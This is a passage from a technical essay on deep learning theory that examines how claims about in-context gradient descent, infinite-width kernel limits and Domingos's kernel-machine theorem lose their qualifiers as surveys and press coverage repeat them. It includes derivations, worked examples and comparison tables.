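The same reader argued that without this requirement the word "optimiser" would apply to every program, since we can always invent a function that is highest when the program does what it already does. (Dherin and colleagues later made a similar point about their own mathematical identity.) On this view, it is still accurate to say that the transformer "implements gradient descent on squared error", as long as nobody takes this to mean that it has a general gradient descent procedure that it applies to squared error. The distinction also matters for language models, because if a model has to work out from its prompt what counts as a good answer,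 a step written for one fixed loss can't explain how it does so.

The person who started the discussion found this definition sensible and added a link to it, but wondered which circuits it would cover. Nobody settled whether a circuit would qualify if it switched between three losses depending on the prompt, or if it did so only when a researcher changed a number inside it. I think the objection succeeds against the single-layer construction, although the argument is about what "optimiser" should mean and doesn't affect the mathematics.

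Von Oswald joined the discussion and agreed that the paper explains the inner workings only of transformers built from attention alone. He wrote that he tried to claim this only for the simple problems studied in the paper. He was also looking for a way to test the idea on pretrained models.

In a second forum post, the writer described misreading the same paper. The writer had heard that GPT learns from prompts by gradient descent, and skimmed the abstract and introduction expecting to find out how. The abstract referred to trained transformers that learn in context, which also describes GPT. The writer skipped the technical phrases in between as jargon, but they turned out to be important. The models were small, mostly had linear attention, and learned only from regression problems. The abstract mentioned regression, so including a qualifier does not ensure that readers notice it.

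According to this post, regression prompts also lack the ambiguity that makes in-context learning interesting in GPT. If a prompt lists three countries with their capitals and then asks for the capital of Germany, the model has already learned the answer. The examples indicate that the user wants an answer rather than another question or a joke. A list of number pairs has no such ambiguity when regression is the model's only task.

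The second post is harsher about Dai and colleagues, and one of its objections can easily be checked against the published paper, which lists four properties that prompting and fine-tuning share. Three are that both use the same examples, process them in the same order, and directly affect only the attention keys and values. Dai and colleagues had restricted their fine-tuning in these ways to make the comparison fair, so finding these similarities afterwards is not evidence. The fourth, that both perform gradient descent, is the claim they were trying to support. The post also suggests that any two changes that improve a model's answers may resemble each other more than either resembles random noise, which was the paper's baseline for attention outputs.

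### What the surveys kept

Surveys matter because many researchers cite them instead of the original papers. The surveys of in-context learning mostly present the gradient descent claim carefully, and their errors tend to be single sentences near accurate ones.

The 2024 revision of the survey by Dong and colleagues keeps two conditions when it describes von Oswald's models as "linear attention-only Transformers with manually constructed parameters". It also reports a debate about whether results from "simplified regression settings" apply in practice, citing Shen and colleagues. It presents this debate as one about the regression papers, although Shen and colleagues also dispute Dai's paper directly. The survey repeats the findings of Dai's paper without noting any objection or mentioning that the derivation removes the softmax. The next paragraph describes in-context learning as a process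 in which "Transformers dynamically select algorithms, such as gradient descent and ridge regression". The survey calls this a theory, but it drops the word "can" and no longer mentions the regression task.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, describe the same sources more carefully. They note that Dai's analysis uses "a relaxed linear attention form", a condition missing from Dai's own abstract, and keep "can implement" for Akyürek's proof. They also give the objections of Deutch, Shen and others about as much space as the original claims. Their main slip is in describing a different paper, by Li and others, which studied a single attention layer on a regression problem that involves softmax. They say it argued theoretically that LLMs learn in context in a way "highly similar to gradient descent", though they mention the single layer at the start of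 the same sentence.

Their table of studies also errs in the other direction. It marks the paper by Deutch and colleagues with the symbol for studies of specially designed models, but they tested pretrained language models. Anyone relying on the table would underestimate how relevant that criticism is.

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, provide the clearest example of a claim losing its qualifiers within a few paragraphs. They begin their section on mechanisms with the two usual assumptions, linear data and a transformer without softmax or feedforward layers. They write that a one-layer transformer "can implement one-step gradient descent", doubt that a pretrained model would have the required weights, and describe Dai's result as "only limited to mathematical equivalence". They also report that Akyürek's bigger models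 did something other than gradient descent, although they call those 16-layer networks "large-scale transformers". But when they turn to practical uses, they write that the section "has indicated that ICL implements a gradient descent vector to achieve successful function learning". This sentence omits both the assumptions and the doubts, and it introduces research on real language models.

In two papers from January 2026, the claim still appears both with and without its qualifiers. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory about language models, attributes the algorithmic explanation to a "camp" that "believes" it. It also calls the mechanism "an open question". *Context Collapse*, a research paper, states in its background section that "Transformers emulate gradient-based learning". A little later, it accurately describes Akyürek's result as showing that transformers "trained on linear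 regression tasks can emulate" such algorithms.

A short citation can keep the qualifier. Ahn and colleagues summarise the earlier work in one sentence, as the claim that transformers "can implement gradient descent on linear regression". They then add that transformers "need specific parameter configurations" to do so. In about thirty words, they include the verb, the task and the condition on the weights.

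### What changed most often

The table compares ten of the loosest statements above with the research they describe. "Stronger" means the statement presents a possibility, hypothesis or similarity as a fact. "Wider" means the statement covers models or tasks that the research did not.

| Statement | Verb | Kind of model | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zewe, "simulates and trains" | Stronger | Kept | Wider |
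| Vice, "do work by" | Stronger | Wider | Wider |
| MIT News, "finds" | Stronger | Wider | Wider |
| *Models within a model*, "deep down contain" | Stronger | Wider | Wider |
| *Large Language Models do Gradient Descent at runtime*, headline | Stronger | Kept | Wider |
| Iyyer, "LLMs can learn" | Kept | Wider | Kept |
| Dong and colleagues, "dynamically select" | Stronger | Wider | Wider |
| Zhou and colleagues, "LLMs perform ICL" | Kept | Wider | Wider |
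| Mao and colleagues, "ICL implements" | Stronger | Wider | Wider |
| *Context Collapse*, "emulate" | Stronger | Wider | Wider |

The task changed in nine of the ten statements, and the verb and the kind of model each changed in eight. A difference of one means little with so few statements, all chosen for their looseness. The overlap is more informative, since six of the ten changed all three at once. "Transformers trained on linear regression can emulate gradient descent" usually loses its conditions together and becomes "transformers emulate gradient descent", which is shorter and still sounds like a summary of the same result.

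## Infinite-width networks and kernels: which limit, and how far away

The qualifier "in the infinite-width limit" is incomplete because it omits how the size of the weights and the learning rate (the step size of gradient descent) change as the network gets wider. A network's width is the number of units in each hidden layer. At infinite width, the network becomes a kernel machine with a fixed kernel under one choice of scaling but not under another.

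### A random network becomes a Gaussian process

The older of the two main results is about networks before training. Radford Neal showed in 1994 that a network with one hidden layer and random weights becomes a Gaussian process as its width goes to infinity. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint bell-curve distribution. Its kernel $K(x,x')$ is the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$.

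The proof uses the central limit theorem. The network's output is a sum of many small independent random terms, one for each hidden unit, so it is approximately Gaussian. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the argument to deep networks by letting the layers' widths go to infinity one at a time, starting with the first.

The Gaussian process lets us make predictions without training a network. We average over only the random functions that fit the training examples, which is exact Bayesian inference and takes some matrix algebra. On two standard image datasets, Lee and colleagues found that these predictions were typically more accurate than those of finite networks trained by gradient descent. As the finite networks grew wider, their accuracy approached that of the Gaussian process.

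The title omits the infinite width, though the abstract includes it. It also omits that the weights are random, which matters because Bayesian inference and gradient descent generally give different predictions even at infinite width, as Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) later showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. The two methods agree if gradient descent trains only the last layer.

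### Why the kernel stops moving

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, dealt with training itself. If the loss is half the squared error, a small gradient step changes the output at any input $x$ by approximately

$$\Delta f(x)\approx-\eta\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr),\qquad K(x,x')=\sum_p\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_p},$$

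where the $\theta_p$ are the network's weights. $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, and it measures how much correcting the output at $x'$ also changes the output at $x$. The formula holds at any width. But $K$ depends on the weights, so it usually changes during training, and standard results about kernel machines don't apply.

Jacot and colleagues proved that as the width goes to infinity, $K$ approaches a fixed kernel and stays there during training. The network's prediction, averaged over random starting weights, then matches ordinary regression with this kernel. Their proof takes the layer widths to infinity one after another and assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. They suspected that smoothness was unnecessary and used ReLU in their experiments.

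A very simple network shows why the kernel stops moving:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}v_j\,u_j\,x .$$

The network has $n$ hidden units and no activation function, which keeps the arithmetic short. Suppose every weight starts at 1 or −1, and $u_j$ and $v_j$ have the same sign in exactly half of the units. The output is then 0 for every input. We train it to return 1 for the input 1, with a learning rate of 0.25.

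The first step moves each weight by $0.25/\sqrt n$, which is 0.025 at width 100 and 0.0025 at width 10,000. Each of these changes raises the output by $0.25/n$, and there are $2n$ weights, so the output rises by 0.5 at either width.

The kernel here is $K(x,x')=k\,x\,x'$, where

$$k=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(u_j^2+v_j^2\bigr).$$

At the start, $k=2$. At width 100, the step increases the size of the weights from 1 to 1.025 in half the units and reduces it to 0.975 in the other half. These changes almost cancel, so $k$ rises only to 2.00125. By the time the network fits the example, $k$ has grown by about 0.4%, compared with about 0.004% at width 10,000.

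Jacot and colleagues saw similar growth in four-layer ReLU networks. After 200 steps, the kernel had visibly "inflated" at width 500 but had barely changed at width 10,000.

They also write that the combined effect of many tiny changes "allows the parameters of the lower layers to learn". This is true of our network in one sense, since the changes to the $u_j$ supply half of the rise in output. But the network's features, the values $u_jx$ that its hidden units compute, hardly change. A very wide network with this scaling fits its training data while its features stay almost as they were at random initialisation.

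### What the known rate says about widths 100 and 10,000

The 2019 paper by Lee and colleagues compares a network with its linearised version, which keeps the slope of the output with respect to each weight fixed at its starting value, and so keeps the kernel fixed too. For squared error and a small enough learning rate, both the change in the network's kernel and the difference between the two models' outputs are at most $C/\sqrt n$ once the width $n$ is large enough.

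Going from width 100 to width 10,000 therefore reduces the bound tenfold. But the theorem doesn't give a value for $C$ or the width at which the bound begins to hold, so we can't use it to calculate how large the difference is at either width. $C$ also varies between problems. In their experiments, the error grew with the size of the training set, so a width that was enough for a few hundred images might not be enough for a million.

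The measured change in the kernel shrank faster with width than the bound requires. Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps, and the change scaled closer to $1/n$ than to $1/\sqrt n$. With $1/n$ scaling, the change would be a hundred times smaller at the larger of the two widths, as in our simple network.

However, a finite network's starting kernel also differs at random from the infinite-width kernel, and this difference shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. If we drew the weights of our simple network from a standard Gaussian instead of using 1 and −1, $k$ would typically differ from 2 by around 10% at width 100 and 1% at width 10,000. A network can therefore follow its own starting kernel closely but be much further from the kernel in the theorem. Lee and colleagues found that a network's own starting kernel predicted its training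 better than the infinite-width one.

### Lazy training in small models

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that multiplying a model's output by a large number keeps its kernel fixed even without large width, provided the output starts near zero. They call this lazy training because the weights barely move.

Multiplying a model's output by a large constant can keep its kernel nearly fixed during training, even if the model has only one weight. Let the model be $h(w)=w^2-1$, starting at $w=1$, and train it to return 1. The weight has to grow to 1.41, and the slope $2w$ rises from 2 to 2.83. If we multiply the output by 100 first, the weight only has to reach 1.005, and $2w$ rises to 2.01. The curve is almost straight over that distance, and the kernel hardly changes because it is the square of the slope, up to a constant factor.

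This also explains the effect of the factor $1/\sqrt n$ in a wide network. For networks with one hidden layer of $n$ randomly initialised units and a factor $\alpha(n)$ in front of the sum, Chizat and colleagues show that training becomes lazy if $n\,\alpha(n)$ goes to infinity. The factor $\alpha(n)=1/\sqrt n$ meets this condition because the product is $\sqrt n$, while $\alpha(n)=1/n$ does not because the product is always 1.

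### An infinite network that learns features

We can try the second scaling on our simple network by replacing $1/\sqrt n$ with $1/n$ and multiplying the learning rate by $n$ to compensate. The starting weights and the training example stay the same.

| Factor | Width | Change in each weight, first step | Change in output, first step | Growth of kernel by the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
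| $1/\sqrt n$ | 100 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| $1/\sqrt n$ | 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.5 | 0.004% |
| $1/n$ | 100 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 36% |
| $1/n$ | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 36% |

With the factor $1/n$, widening the network does not reduce how much the kernel changes. The weights and features change by the same amount at every width, including in the limit.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, turned this contrast into a general theorem. It covers scalings in which powers of the width set the multiplier on each layer's weights, the initial size of those weights, and the learning rate. Under some of these scalings, the outputs grow without bound as the width increases. Under others, training does not change the network's function. Each of the rest has an infinite-width limit that either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The theorem assumes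 one of two smooth activation functions and a number of training steps that does not grow with the width.

PyTorch's default scaling leads to a kernel limit, because its learning rate has to shrink as $1/n$ to keep training stable. Yang and Hu stress that this result concerns the infinite-width limit and is consistent with the feature learning that people observe in ordinary, finite-width networks. They propose a modified scaling, the maximal update parametrization, under which every layer keeps learning features as the width grows.

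The choice of limit matters in practice for pretraining, in which a network learns from one large dataset before someone adapts it to another task. In a kernel limit, the features after pretraining are still the random initial ones, so a new output layer trained on them gains nothing from pretraining. Yang and Hu tested this with Word2Vec, an early method for learning a vector for each word from text. The vectors for American cities and states formed separate groups in the feature-learning limit but were essentially random in the kernel limit. Yang and Hu call the lack of feature learning "a fatal weakness" of the kernel theory as a model of practical networks.

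Yang and Hu's theorem also corrects a conclusion in the 2019 paper by Lee and colleagues, who found the linear behaviour under two scalings and took this as a sign that it was "due to increase in width rather than the particular parameterization". Both scalings are on the kernel side of Yang and Hu's division, so comparing them could not have shown that scaling matters.

### Finite networks compared with their kernels

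The experiments on realistic networks seem to contradict this. Lee and colleagues trained a modified wide residual network, an image-recognition model with 1,024 channels per layer, on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained its linearised version on the same images, and their outputs and accuracy stayed close throughout training. They suggested that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" may be in this regime.

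Chizat and colleagues used the same dataset and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained widened versions of two well-known image networks normally, and again with the output multiplied by ten million to make training lazy.

| Network | Training | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | Standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11 | Lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
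| ResNet | Standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet | Lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The gaps of 28 and 34 percentage points on test images probably overstate the disadvantage of a fixed kernel, because the lazy networks did not fit even their training images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this failure to a linear problem that gradient descent solves very slowly. They cite another linearised network, designed to avoid this difficulty, that reached 77.4%, and a method based on random features that reached 84.2%. Both scores are still below those of the standard networks.

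These findings are compatible because the two groups tested different conditions. Lee and colleagues showed that a network can match its linearisation under conditions chosen to favour linear behaviour, including great width and a small learning rate. Chizat and colleagues trained ordinary networks for accuracy and showed that lazy versions of them do much worse. They claim that the networks which perform well "are far from this asymptotic behavior", not that wide networks cannot be lazy. Their result seems the better guide to networks in practical use, though both groups' experiments used small images and networks that are now old.

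Later theory has developed both limits. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) derives a kernel limit and a feature-learning limit for adaptive optimisers such as Adam, across a very wide range of architectures. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) studies a scaling under which deep networks start out trivial but, in one case, learn features in every layer after the first gradient step. At the end of 2024, *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, whose subtitle refers to going beyond the kernel theory, still called that theory "one of the most successful tools" for analysing training.

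### How the limit was repeated

Most of the repetitions here keep some version of the infinite-width qualifier, which is hard to miss. It appears in the 2021 Quanta Magazine article as "idealized versions", and the researchers interviewed for it also qualified their statements. Jacot said that "at least in some cases neural networks can behave like kernel methods", and Belkin discussed what would follow "if we establish absolute, complete equivalence".

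The article does omit the scaling. It reports that an infinite-width network "is always equivalent to a kernel that never changes during training", given certain random starting weights and the assumption that individual weights change very little. The statement is correct under that assumption. But the small changes result from the scaling, not from width alone, and Yang and Hu had described infinitely wide networks without that scaling the year before. A reader would reasonably conclude that infinite width leads to only one kind of network.

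EPFL's *NTK*, an undated article from Jacot's university, replaces the infinite-width limit with "very large ANNs" (artificial neural networks), for which it says training becomes surprisingly easy and typically reaches the best possible score. This is a stronger claim, because a network with billions of weights is very large by any ordinary standard, but the limit theorem doesn't cover it. The article partly corrects this near the end, where it calls medium-sized networks "surprisingly more challenging" and describes the kernel's evolution during training as a central question.

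Research papers often compromise by writing "sufficiently wide". *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* states that a fixed kernel approximates the network's training well when the width is "sufficiently large". This wording doesn't imply that any particular network is wide enough, but it is still too broad unless the scaling is named, because no width is sufficient for the $1/n$ network in the table above.

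The Gaussian process result loses its infinite-width condition mostly in titles and headings. *Implicit Priors for Knowledge Sharing in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) has a section called "Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes", but the section's first sentence specifies an "infinite width single layer neural network". *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) keeps the condition in its title with one word, "Wide". It reports that Neal's result holds "under certain conditions" and suggests that some finite networks in the literature may be very close to the limit.

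*Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) is the most careful of these. It credits Jacot and colleagues with proving that the kernel converges as all layer widths go to infinity, for training times up to a fixed bound. The bound is easy to overlook, but it matters because a network trained for long enough may drift away from its starting kernel even if each step changes the network very little.

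Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, also keep the infinite-width condition, describing the neural tangent kernel as applying "in the infinite limit of network width". They then claim that finite classifiers have an exact kernel form, with a kernel built from the whole training path instead of the starting weights.

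## The claim that every trained network is a kernel machine

The infinite-width results cover only very wide networks with a particular scaling. In November 2020 Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, posted *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. Its theorem needs neither condition and covers any differentiable model, provided the training steps are very small. The theorem's kernel compares two inputs over the whole course of training.

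### Deriving the theorem

The proof is short. Let $f_t(x)$ be the model's output at time $t$ during training, and let the loss $L$ be the sum of the losses on the individual training examples. Domingos replaces the separate steps of gradient descent with gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously:

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\nabla L(w).$$

By the chain rule, the output at any input $x$ then changes at the rate

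$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt}=\nabla_w f_t(x)\cdot\frac{dw}{dt}=-\sum_i \ell_i'(t)\,K_t(x,x_i),\qquad K_t(x,x')=\nabla_w f_t(x)\cdot\nabla_w f_t(x').$$

Here $\ell_i'(t)$ is the derivative of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the model's output on that example. For half the squared error, it is just the current error. $K_t$ is the neural tangent kernel from the previous section, computed at the current weights. Integrating from the start of training to time $T$ gives

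$$f_T(x)=f_0(x)-\sum_i\int_0^T \ell_i'(t)\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt .$$

To make this look like a kernel machine, Domingos defines the path kernel $K(x,x_i)=\int_0^T K_t(x,x_i)\,dt$, then multiplies and divides each term by it:

$$f_T(x)=\sum_i a_i\,K(x,x_i)+b,\qquad a_i=-\frac{\int_0^T \ell_i'(t)\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt}{\int_0^T K_t(x,x_i)\,dt},\qquad b=f_0(x).$$

Each $a_i$ is an average of $-\ell_i'$ over training, weighted by the tangent kernel, and $b$ is the output of the untrained model.

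Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, point out that the chain-rule equation is a kernel machine at each moment. Its coefficients depend only on the training examples, and its kernel is symmetric. But the equation gives the output's rate of change, and the difficulties start when we add up the changes.

### Finite steps

Real training uses finite steps, so it does not follow gradient flow exactly. Suppose the loss is $w^2/2$ and training starts at $w=1$, with the step size times the number of steps equal to 1. Gradient flow, which takes infinitesimal steps, ends at $e^{-1}$, or about 0.368. Ten steps of 0.1 end at about 0.349, and a single step of 1 ends at 0.

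Courtois and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over the actual training steps. The remaining error is at most proportional to the sum of the squared step sizes. It disappears for linear regression because the output is linear in the weights.

*Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) keeps the integral and adds a correction, which is half the step size times a term that depends on the curvature of the loss. In our example, with steps of 0.1, the corrected answer is $e^{-1.05}$, or 0.350, close to the true 0.349. With a single step of 1, the corrected answer is 0.223, still far from the true 0.

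The same three researchers had already extended the theorem to training methods people use in practice, including Adam and training on random batches of examples, in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026). Their result describes the model's expected output, with an error proportional to the step size, and requires a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU. Within these limits, the step-size condition seems fairly well understood, and it is probably what "approximately" refers to in Domingos's title.

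### Coefficients that depend on the query

Even when the steps are infinitesimal, Domingos's formula differs from a kernel machine in a more serious way. A kernel machine's coefficients and constant do not depend on the new input, but those in his formula do, as he acknowledges in his first remark after the theorem. This dependence is easy to miss because he writes $a_i$ and $b$, as one would for an ordinary kernel machine. Courtois and colleagues write $a_n(x)$ and $b(x)$ instead, and call the dependence of the coefficients on $x$ "difficult to interpret".

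Suppose there is one training example and training lasts two units of time. The value of $-\ell'$ is 1 during the first unit and 0.2 during the second, because the model has mostly fitted the example by then. Two queries have these tangent kernels with the example:

| Query | Tangent kernel, first unit | Tangent kernel, second unit | Path kernel | Coefficient | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
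| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The path kernel assigns A and B the same similarity to the training example, so a kernel machine with only that example would have to change its output by the same amount for both. The trained model changes its output twice as much for A as for B, because A resembled the example while the error was still large.

If the coefficients could depend on the query in any way, the formula would be trivial, because with any kernel and a single training example it could exactly reproduce any function, trained or not, wherever the kernel is not zero. For a query where the function's output is 10 and the kernel's value is 4, the coefficient would be 2.5, and the same division would give the coefficient for every other query.

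Domingos's coefficients are specific averages of the loss derivative, so they can't be chosen freely in this way. On a slide from a later talk, he notes that they depend on the query "only through kernels". As long as the tangent kernel stays positive, each coefficient must lie between the smallest and largest values that $-\ell_i'$ took during training, so we couldn't choose 2.5 in the example above. These limits are a fair reply to the charge that the formula is empty. But the formula still isn't a kernel machine, because each coefficient depends on the whole history of the tangent kernel and not just on its total.

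The reply also weakens if the tangent kernel changes sign. A query with tangent kernels of 1 and then −1 has a path kernel of 0, but its output changes by $1-0.2=0.8$, and no coefficient multiplied by 0 gives 0.8. The integral formula still holds for this query, so the problem comes only from dividing by the path kernel.

The constant $b$ can hide even more than the coefficients. If we apply the theorem only to the last minute of a long training run, $b$ is the model from a minute before the end, which may already do nearly everything the final model does. The same is true if we fine-tune a pretrained model and count only the fine-tuning as training.

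### Moving the coefficients into the kernel

In his second remark, Domingos offers a way to fix the coefficients. We can leave the loss derivatives inside the integral and treat the result as the kernel:

$$K_{\text{loss}}(x,x_i)=\int_0^T \ell_i'(t)\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt .$$

Every coefficient is then −1, whatever the query. But this kernel is not symmetric, because it uses the loss only on its second input. Suppose two training examples have a tangent kernel of 2 throughout, and the loss derivative has size 1 and then 0.2 on one of them but stays at 1 on the other. Ignoring signs, the new kernel is 2.4 in one order and 4 in the other. The kernel is undefined when its second input is a query without a label. Most kernel theory requires symmetry because it treats a kernel as an inner product in some space of features.

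In an appendix to *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried a variant that puts only the size of the loss derivative into the kernel and leaves its sign in the coefficient. This requires that the sign never change during training, which for squared error means that no training prediction ever crosses its target. Their constant still depends on the query. The appendix is titled "Finite-width Neural Networks are Kernel Machines", although the sentence that introduces the theorem includes the word "approximately". Bell and colleagues later objected that the size of the loss derivative also belongs to only one of the two inputs, so the function is still not symmetric and therefore not a kernel. The objection looks correct to me, since the calculation with 2.4 and 4 used only sizes.

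*Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) uses a related kernel that does keep its symmetry. This loss path kernel compares the gradients of the loss at two points instead of the gradients of the output. By the same chain-rule argument, the loss on a new point equals its initial loss minus a sum of these kernel values with constant coefficients. But computing a loss requires a label, so the formula gives the model's loss on a labelled point and not its prediction for an unlabelled one.

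### An exact version for finite steps

Bell and colleagues' 2023 result applies to classifiers and avoids the problem of the missing label by defining the model's output as the logarithm of the probability it gives to each class. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier, is minus this number for the correct class, so its derivative with respect to the output is always −1 for that class and 0 for the others. If training raises the probability of the correct class from 0.5 to 0.9, the derivative with respect to that class's raw score, which goes into the softmax, changes from −0.5 to −0.1, but the derivative with respect to the log-probability stays at −1. The variation moves from the coefficients into the kernel, and it enters symmetrically because the kernel uses gradients of log-probabilities for both inputs.

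For losses whose derivative does change, such as squared error, Bell and colleagues prove the weaker result that the trained model is a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step. They leave open which other losses would allow a single kernel.

Their method also removes the error from finite steps. Suppose a step moves $w$ from 1 to 1.2 in the model $f(x)=w^2x$. At $x=1$, the output rises by 0.44. The slope with respect to $w$ is 2 at the start of the step, which predicts a rise of 0.40. The average slope along the step is 2.2, which gives exactly 0.44. Bell and colleagues therefore average the query's gradient over the straight line between successive weights. For the training examples, they use the gradient at the start of the step, because that gradient determined how the weights moved.

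The kernel therefore handles queries and training examples differently, which would again break the symmetry. Bell and colleagues restore it by giving every point a hidden label that marks it as a training point or a test point, so an image from the training set counts as a different point when someone submits it as a query. This is legitimate mathematics, and they say that the resulting kernel is "non-standard but valid" and that its output may be discontinuous. But the hidden label makes the kernel less like a natural measure of similarity.

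The representation is exact only if the untrained network also gives the same output for every input, because otherwise the constant depends on the query. Bell and colleagues meet this condition by setting the last layer's weights to zero before training, and note that the formula is only approximate for a network that starts out differently. In their abstract, they omit the condition and claim an exact representation of "any finite-size parametric classification model" trained with gradient descent. Bell uses weaker wording in his 2024 dissertation, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, where he describes the two chapters on this theory as starting from networks as "approximations of kernel machines" and arriving at a representation with bilinear maps, which need not be symmetric.

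On a small problem with three classes, the kernel reproduced the network's output to within rounding error. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, Bell and colleagues saved the weights at every training step, computed a gradient for every training example with those weights, and averaged the query's gradient over 200 points within each step. Using one point per step, as in the earlier path kernel, did not give an accurate match.

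With either kernel, we have to train the network before we can build the kernel machine that is supposed to be equivalent to it. By contrast, we can calculate the infinite-width kernel from the architecture without training anything. A path kernel also depends on the training set, so replacing one example can change the similarity between every pair of inputs.

### How Domingos restated the theorem

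Domingos states the claim both carefully and loosely in his paper. The title includes "approximately", and in the abstract he calls deep networks "mathematically approximately equivalent to kernel machines". In the discussion they are "in fact kernel machines". Even the careful version is incomplete. A reader would take "approximately" to mean that the match becomes exact as the steps shrink, and it does, but the match is with a formula whose coefficients depend on the query.

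He also gave a talk called *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*. On the overview slide he sets out the common claim that deep networks discover new representations and answers, "They're just kernel machines with a particular kernel". He is more careful on later slides, where he states the theorem with its limit and mentions both the small learning rate and the coefficients' dependence on the query. On the last slide of the proof, he puts his formula next to the general formula for a kernel machine and writes "QED". The two look identical, but $b$ is a single learned number in the general formula and the whole initial model in his. The slides are undated, so we can't tell whether his wording became looser over time, but the paper suggests that he used both the loose and the careful wording from the start.

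*Uncovering secrets of the "black box"*, an interview with Domingos that his university's Allen School published in December 2020, contains none of the qualifiers. He says that "all gradient descent does is memorize the training examples" and then compare new examples with them. Asked how colleagues would react, he says some may resist the result and adds that "a theorem is a theorem".

The theorem is not about memorising, however. Linear regression shows this well, because Courtois and colleagues' formula is exact for it. If we fit a line through the origin to the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ by gradient flow from zero, the result is $y=2x$. We can write the prediction at 3 as a sum of comparisons with the two examples:

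$$0.4\,(3\cdot1)+0.8\,(3\cdot2)=6 .$$

This is a true kernel machine, but the fitted model stores only the number 2, and it would still store only one number if we had trained it on a million examples. Domingos makes nearly the same point in the interview when he explains how a network's weights combine its training examples. To compute $3\times5+3\times7+3\times9$, he says, we can store the sum of 5, 7 and 9, which is 21, and multiply it by 3. But nobody can recover the 5, the 7 and the 9 from 21. Large networks do memorise some of their training data, and the evidence for that comes from testing them.

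In February 2021, the blog infoproc covered the paper in a post that the trade publication Machine Learning Times reprinted as *Gradient Descent Models Are Kernel Machines (Deep Learning)* (2021). The title drops "approximately". The reprinted paragraphs explain that the kernel compares gradients along the training path, and they keep the condition that the loss must be a sum over the training examples. They don't mention small steps or query-dependent coefficients, and they describe the output as "simply a weighted (linear) sum of kernel values". The blogger concludes that a network is unlikely to do well on inputs that differ strongly, as measured by the kernel, from all its training examples, unless the process that generated the data is regular enough to help. The choice of measure is important because in the regression example, 1,000 is far from both training inputs, but its kernel values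 with them are very large and the model correctly predicts 2,000.

### Whether the theorem rules out learned representations

In the interview, Domingos also concludes that "there is not much representation learning going on inside these networks". The argument is that a classical kernel machine uses a similarity measure chosen beforehand, so if a deep network is a kernel machine, it must also use fixed features and can't have discovered any.

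The weak point is that the path kernel is not fixed beforehand. A small model shows how much it can change:

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\,(u_1^2x_1+u_2^2x_2).$$

Its tangent kernel is $u_1^2x_1x_1'+u_2^2x_2x_2'$. If both weights start at 1, this is the ordinary inner product. The inputs $(1,5)$ and $(1,-5)$ then have a kernel value of −24, so a training step that raises the output for one lowers it for the other. Suppose the model is then trained by gradient flow to return twice the first coordinate, using the examples $(1,0)$ with target 2 and $(0,1)$ with target 0. The weight $u_1$ approaches 2 and $u_2$ approaches 0, so the kernel approaches $4x_1x_1'$ and its value for the same two inputs approaches 4. The model has learned from the data to ignore the second coordinate and treat these two inputs as alike. This is a very simple form of representation learning, and Domingos's integral formula holds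 throughout.

Domingos could reply that gradient descent has only selected features from a space that the architecture fixed in advance. This is true of any learned representation, because the architecture determines every set of features that a network's hidden layers could compute. When people say that networks learn representations, they mean that training picks a useful set. The theorem applies both to lazy training, in which the features barely move, and to the scaling under which Yang and Hu showed that features keep changing at any width, so it can't be evidence that a network is in one case rather than the other.

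Later work with path kernels has mostly found that the kernel does change. Bell and colleagues conclude that most contributions to a prediction measure "an overall change in the network's internal representation", and that a trained network does only a trivial calculation once it has transformed its input. They reached this conclusion, which is nearly the opposite of Domingos's, with a stricter version of his theorem. In their paper on training with random batches, Guo and colleagues note that the coefficients depend on the query, and their experiments show that the kernel's structure comes to reflect the classes in the data. Yet they write in the introduction that the theory "challenges the view that deep learning autonomously discovers novel representations".

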